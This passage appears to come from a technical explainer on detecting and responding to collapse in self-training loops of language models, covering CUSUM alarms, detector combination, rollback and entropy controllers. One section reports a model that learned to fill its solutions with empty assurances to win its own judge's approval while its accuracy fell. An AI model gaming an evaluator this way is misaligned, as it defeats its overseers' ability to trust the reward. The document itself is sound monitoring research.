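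Checking generations less often can shorten the warning or miss it entirely. In the example where entropy fell below half its starting value in generation 16, a developer who checked every generation would have seen the 10% fall in generation 12, while one who checked every fifth generation would have seen it only in generation 15. The median lead in Zhang's main experiment was two generations, and checking every third generation would miss a third of warnings with that lead.

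A small test is enough to catch a sudden collapse. Suppose accuracy drops from 80% to 5%. If the developer tests ten random problems at each check and raises an alarm when the model solves three or fewer, the chance of a false alarm at 80% accuracy and the chance of missing the collapse are each about 0.1%. Detecting a smaller decline, from 35% to 25%, takes about 330 problems per check. A developer could run a small test every few steps and a large one less often.

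Here too, repeated attempts at the same problem can't replace testing on more problems. If a model always solves 30% of problems and never solves the rest, 16 attempts at one randomly chosen problem give an estimate of its overall solve rate with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. One attempt at each of 16 randomly chosen problems reduces that to 11 points.

The right interval between checks also depends on the training settings. In He and colleagues' experiments, the fastest collapse came within 20 steps, so a check every 50 steps would have missed it. The same schedule would have allowed about 20 checks before the slowest collapse.

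## Combining the signals and responding to an alarm

Different kinds of damage appear first in different measurements, so a developer has to combine several. For each of the three failures, the table lists a signal that is likely to change early, one that is likely to miss the failure, and a test that can confirm it.

| Failure | Likely to change first | Likely to miss it | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|---|
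| Repeated sampling loses rare cases | Coverage of a verified list of rare items | Average test score | Asking the model directly about the missing items |
| Training exploits a flawed evaluator | Acceptance rate of each recurring type of wrong answer | The evaluator's overall acceptance rate | Accuracy on the hidden answer key |
| Sharpening | Answer entropy on fixed questions | Pass@1, which can rise throughout | Share of external questions solved in many attempts |

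These orderings come mainly from the arithmetic of each failure. Real loops can combine failures, as in Zhang's image classifier, where sharpened labels reduced entropy before rare cases disappeared.

### A monitoring design

In each generation of a hypothetical loop, a model writes 100,000 answers, a judge model filters them, and the developer trains on the answers that remain, saving ten checkpoints during training. The developer monitors the loop with four fixed collections: 200 probe questions, half of them open-ended; a list of verified rare items with 200 questions about them; 2,000 external questions with a hidden answer key; and a set of human-written passages. The developer also keeps a private reserve of questions for confirming alarms.

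| When | What to measure | Answers to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Everything in the per-generation rows, twice, on the unchanged model | 12,400 |
| Each checkpoint | Accuracy on 100 external questions, answer length, and next-token entropy and loss on the human passages | 100 |
| Each generation | Answer entropy, from 20 answers to each probe question | 4,000 |
| Each generation | External accuracy, and the judge's false-acceptance rate for each type of error | 2,000 |
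| Each generation | Accuracy on the rare-item questions | 200 |
| Each generation | Rare-item coverage and data entropy in the new training data; step and cumulative drift on the probe answers | None |

This adds 7,200 answers per generation, about 7% of what the loop already produces, plus 2,000 judge verdicts. Measuring drift also requires running earlier models over existing answers, which takes less compute than generating new ones.

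Measuring the unchanged model twice shows only how much the results vary by chance. Control runs are needed to show how much they change in a healthy run, and one may not be enough. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studied agents that learn a model of their environment. Five of eight runs with identical code collapsed, and a correlation found in a single run did not hold in others.

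Xie and Hu recommend a simpler routine but did not test it. In each round, the developer tracks rare cases, diversity and how quickly loss improves with more data or computing power, then rates each measurement green, amber or red based on its normal variation. None of these measurements shows whether answers are correct, so all three could stay green in a loop that exploits a flawed evaluator.

### A cumulative-sum alarm

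A slow decline can continue through many checks without any single reading looking abnormal. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. If x_t is the number of standard deviations by which reading t falls below its normal value, the running total is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

starting from S_0 = 0. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold h. Subtracting k keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and the floor at zero prevents a series of good readings from masking a later decline.

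In the following example, normal accuracy is 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, k is 0.5 and h is 4.

| Check | Accuracy | Standard deviations below normal | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 78% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 78% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 77% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 78% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 76% | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The alarm goes off at check 8, although no reading is more than two standard deviations below normal.

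If readings are independent and follow a bell curve, these settings give a false alarm about once in 340 checks. They detect a lasting fall of one standard deviation after about eight checks on average, while an alarm based on a single reading, with the same false-alarm rate, takes about 25. For a sudden fall of three standard deviations, both methods take about two checks.

More generally, CUSUM adds up the logarithm of how many times more probable each reading is after the change than before it (*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). For a bell curve that shifts by one standard deviation, this equals x − 0.5. Using the wrong distribution can delay the alarm. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looked for the point where a model starts inventing facts, a CUSUM based on bell curves took 41 tokens to respond. A version that learned from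 data took 11 to 13 tokens for the cases it caught, at the same false-alarm rate.

Successive checkpoints of one model are not independent, so the figure of 340 checks is only a guide. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has a similar problem with overlapping stretches of text, so it treats its threshold as an empirical setting that does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. Anyone monitoring a self-training loop would have to set the threshold using healthy runs.

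CUSUM also depends heavily on the developer's estimate of normal accuracy. If that estimate is an average of five readings, its standard error is 0.45 standard deviations, nearly as large as k. An estimate that is too high by that much causes a false alarm about every 32 checks instead of every 340.

The decline may also have started before the developer measured the baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found this in long conversations, where performance declined from the first turn. With the overall false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best detector caught only 6.7% of later changes. In a self-training loop, the developer can avoid this problem for accuracy by using generation 0 as the baseline. Generation 0 is a poor baseline for entropy because healthy learning also lowers it, so the developer could instead compare each generation's entropy with that of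 the same generation in a healthy control run.

### Several detectors at once

Using more detectors produces more false alarms. If four independent detectors each raise a false alarm in 5% of healthy generations, at least one will raise a false alarm in 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of them. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but only if the detectors provide separate evidence. The table shows a hypothetical case in which collapse begins in 5% of generations and each detector catches 60% of collapses.

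| Alarm rule | False alarms | Collapses caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of four independent detectors | 18.5% | 97.4% | 21.7% |
| Any two of four independent detectors | 1.4% | 82.1% | 75.5% |
| Any two of four, when three always agree | 5.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% |

In the last row, the three matching detectors always satisfy the rule together, so the four perform no better than one. Entropy, rare-item coverage and drift rarely match exactly, but the same sampling error can affect all three. Four detectors with an average error correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for panels of judges.

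One solution is to group the signals by what they measure. Entropy, coverage and drift describe the model's outputs, while external accuracy and the false-acceptance rate require known correct answers. An alarm from either group could prompt further tests, and alarms from both could justify stopping the loop. Requiring both alarms before taking any action would miss too many collapses, since two independent detectors that each catch 60% of collapses would both catch only 36%.

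### Recovery in *Silent Collapse*

Zhang tested how well a damaged model recovers, using four checkpoints from one unregulated TinyStories run. Zhang trained each checkpoint further on a fixed pool of synthetic text mixed with a small share of real text. The table shows perplexity after this training.

| Checkpoint | 0.5% real text, 400 steps | 2% real text, 800 steps | 10% real text, 1,600 steps |
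|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

Zhang concludes that a model becomes steadily harder to repair before the damage is visible, but the experiment provides little evidence for this. Generation 4 recovered better than generation 2 under all three budgets. Recovery with the smallest budget was much worse from generation 6 onwards, but generation 6 was also the median generation of visible collapse across Zhang's five runs. The experiment tested recovery in a single run, so it cannot show how much these results vary by chance.

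With the largest budget, all four checkpoints reached similar perplexities, which is some evidence against Xie and Hu's view that recovery from collapse is nearly impossible. But recovery was incomplete. Runs in which Zhang limited the synthetic share from the start ended with lower perplexities, from 11 to 14.

A stronger test would use more starting points. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) offers a possible design, although it did not use language models. It selected 23 healthy checkpoints, damaged training by randomly reversing the learning signal, and then resumed normal training. In each comparison, all methods started from the same checkpoint.

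### Using entropy to control the loop

Zhang also used entropy to adjust the share of synthetic data. The controller calculates a trust value from the previous generation's entropy, H_{g−1}, and the starting entropy, H_0:

τ = max(0.2, min(1, (H_{g−1}/H_0)²))

The controller then uses τ to reduce the planned synthetic share. If entropy has fallen to 70% of its starting value, τ is 0.49. Assuming the controller multiplies the planned share by τ, a planned share of 100% becomes 49%.

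| How the synthetic share was set | Average share | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unregulated | 89% | 189,000,000 |
| Constant | 50% | 13.7 |
| Entropy controller | 27% | 11.9 |
| Controller with trust values in random order | 29% | 11.6 |
| Constant | 27% | 10.9 |

Every limit on synthetic data prevented collapse, but the controller did slightly worse than a constant share of 27%. Shuffling the trust values gave a similar average perplexity, though results varied much more between runs. The amount of synthetic data therefore seems to have mattered more than using entropy to decide when to add it.

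Zhang points out that the 27% constant came from the controller's own average, which a developer would not know in advance. But a developer who guessed 50% would still have avoided collapse. Zhang also expects a controller to do better than a constant when the reliability of the data changes, but did not test this.

According to the preprint, the controller needs no continued access to real data beyond its fixed prompts. But if synthetic text made up 27% of the mixture, the other 73% was presumably real.

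The same issue affects the GPT-2 experiment. The regulated run ended with a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 29.7 for the loop with 10% real data. The trust value settled near 0.5, so if the planned synthetic share was 100%, about half the training text in the regulated run was real.

### Adding a few correct answers

A few known answers might correct a flawed evaluator, whereas controlling the share of synthetic data does not. In the preprint *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge its own solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems. They rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost matching training on correct answers.

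When training continued for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances and repetitions of the final answer. Averaging its verdicts with those of three frozen models from other families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts then included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for some of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined slightly when they did it for only 1%. They suggest that these examples anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

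The logarithm may help explain why so few answers had such a large effect. If empty assurances raise the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward increases by only 0.095. If the judge can see the correct answer and gives "yes" a probability of 0.001 for a wrong solution, the reward is −6.9. That penalty outweighs more than 70 of those gains. A judge that only accepts or rejects answers might need more correct examples.

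This experiment used one generator and one set of problems, so the 1% figure may not apply elsewhere. An audit would also need a set of answers the judge has not seen.

### Choosing a response

In the loop with the flawed evaluator from the first section, accuracy peaks at 95.5% in generation 3 and falls to 91.3% by generation 10. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the response chosen at generation 10.

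| Response at generation 10 | Accuracy ten generations later |
|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 78.5% |
| Stop | 91.3% |
| Roll back to generation 3 and stop | 95.5% |
| Roll back to generation 3 and continue unchanged | 88.4% |
| Make 10% of each training set correct human answers | 92.0% |
| Use an evaluator that accepts only 10% of the previously undetectable errors | Almost 100% |

Rolling back without changing the evaluator only delays the decline. Adding 10% fresh data is just enough to stop it, because the evaluator accepts right answers 90% as often as undetectable errors. With 5% fresh data, accuracy would keep falling toward 50%. Replacing the evaluator works best here because it removes the cause, but a developer may not have a better one.

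The best response depends on the failure. A better evaluator cannot restore rare facts that have disappeared from the data, and fresh data can restore them only if it includes them. Rolling back to an earlier model can recover them immediately if that model still has them. When majority voting reinforces wrong answers, the developer can stop training or replace some of the voted answers with correct ones.

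Stopping training is the simplest response, but it doesn't fix the cause. Rentschler and Roberts avoided the collapse by stopping when validation accuracy peaked, though the judge remained vulnerable. In Lin's code-training experiments, early stopping only limited the damage.

To roll back a model that has deteriorated, a developer needs the saved training state and the position in the data as well as the model's parameters. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes recovery from crashed processes and lost devices, which requires the same saved material.

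Choosing a checkpoint to roll back to can also be difficult. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, validation loss kept improving as the agents collapsed, and in one comparison the run with the worst late validation loss performed best. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss could therefore have restored a collapsed agent. External test results are a safer basis for choosing.

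The developer must also decide what to do with the data produced since that checkpoint. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robotics contest, describes returning to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and training it on everything collected since. This reliably helped the robot's control program escape habits that continuous training had reinforced. But in a self-training loop, the newer data may have caused the damage, so the developer should audit it before reusing it.

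Xie and Hu's plan for a red alert is to reduce the synthetic share, make sampling more varied, add human data and only then return to a stable checkpoint. That order may suit a gradual loss of diversity, but it could waste time after a sudden fall. The plan also doesn't include replacing the evaluator.

### When a signal becomes a training target

Raising the sampling temperature, one way to make sampling more varied, can silence an entropy alarm even if the model has regained nothing.

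Training directly on a signal creates a similar problem, as with Ding's bonus for balanced answers. With p̄ the average probability of plus across a batch of problems, the bonus is

β[−p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

where β sets its strength. The bonus is largest when p̄ is 0.5, but it still allows the model to become certain about each individual problem. Ding calculated that any β above 0.5 should prevent the model from drifting toward the same answer for everything.

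This worked in simulations with only one shared direction, where no run collapsed and accuracy stayed close to the level it reached through sharpening alone. In the small Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, two of eight with β = 0.25, and none with β at 0.5 or higher. Accuracy still fell to about chance in every setting.

The Transformer had several ways to shift many answers together, and Ding measured their strength before majority-vote training began. The shift toward a single answer had a strength of about 14,500, and the next three measured 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300. The effect of an update on its own problem averaged only 94. Once the bonus blocked the strongest shift, another could take over while keeping plus and minus balanced, which would explain the arbitrary rule the network learned.

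Accuracy on held-out problems still revealed the failure because it was not part of the reward. A developer who adds an entropy bonus or an entropy-based controller needs at least one measurement that does not influence training.
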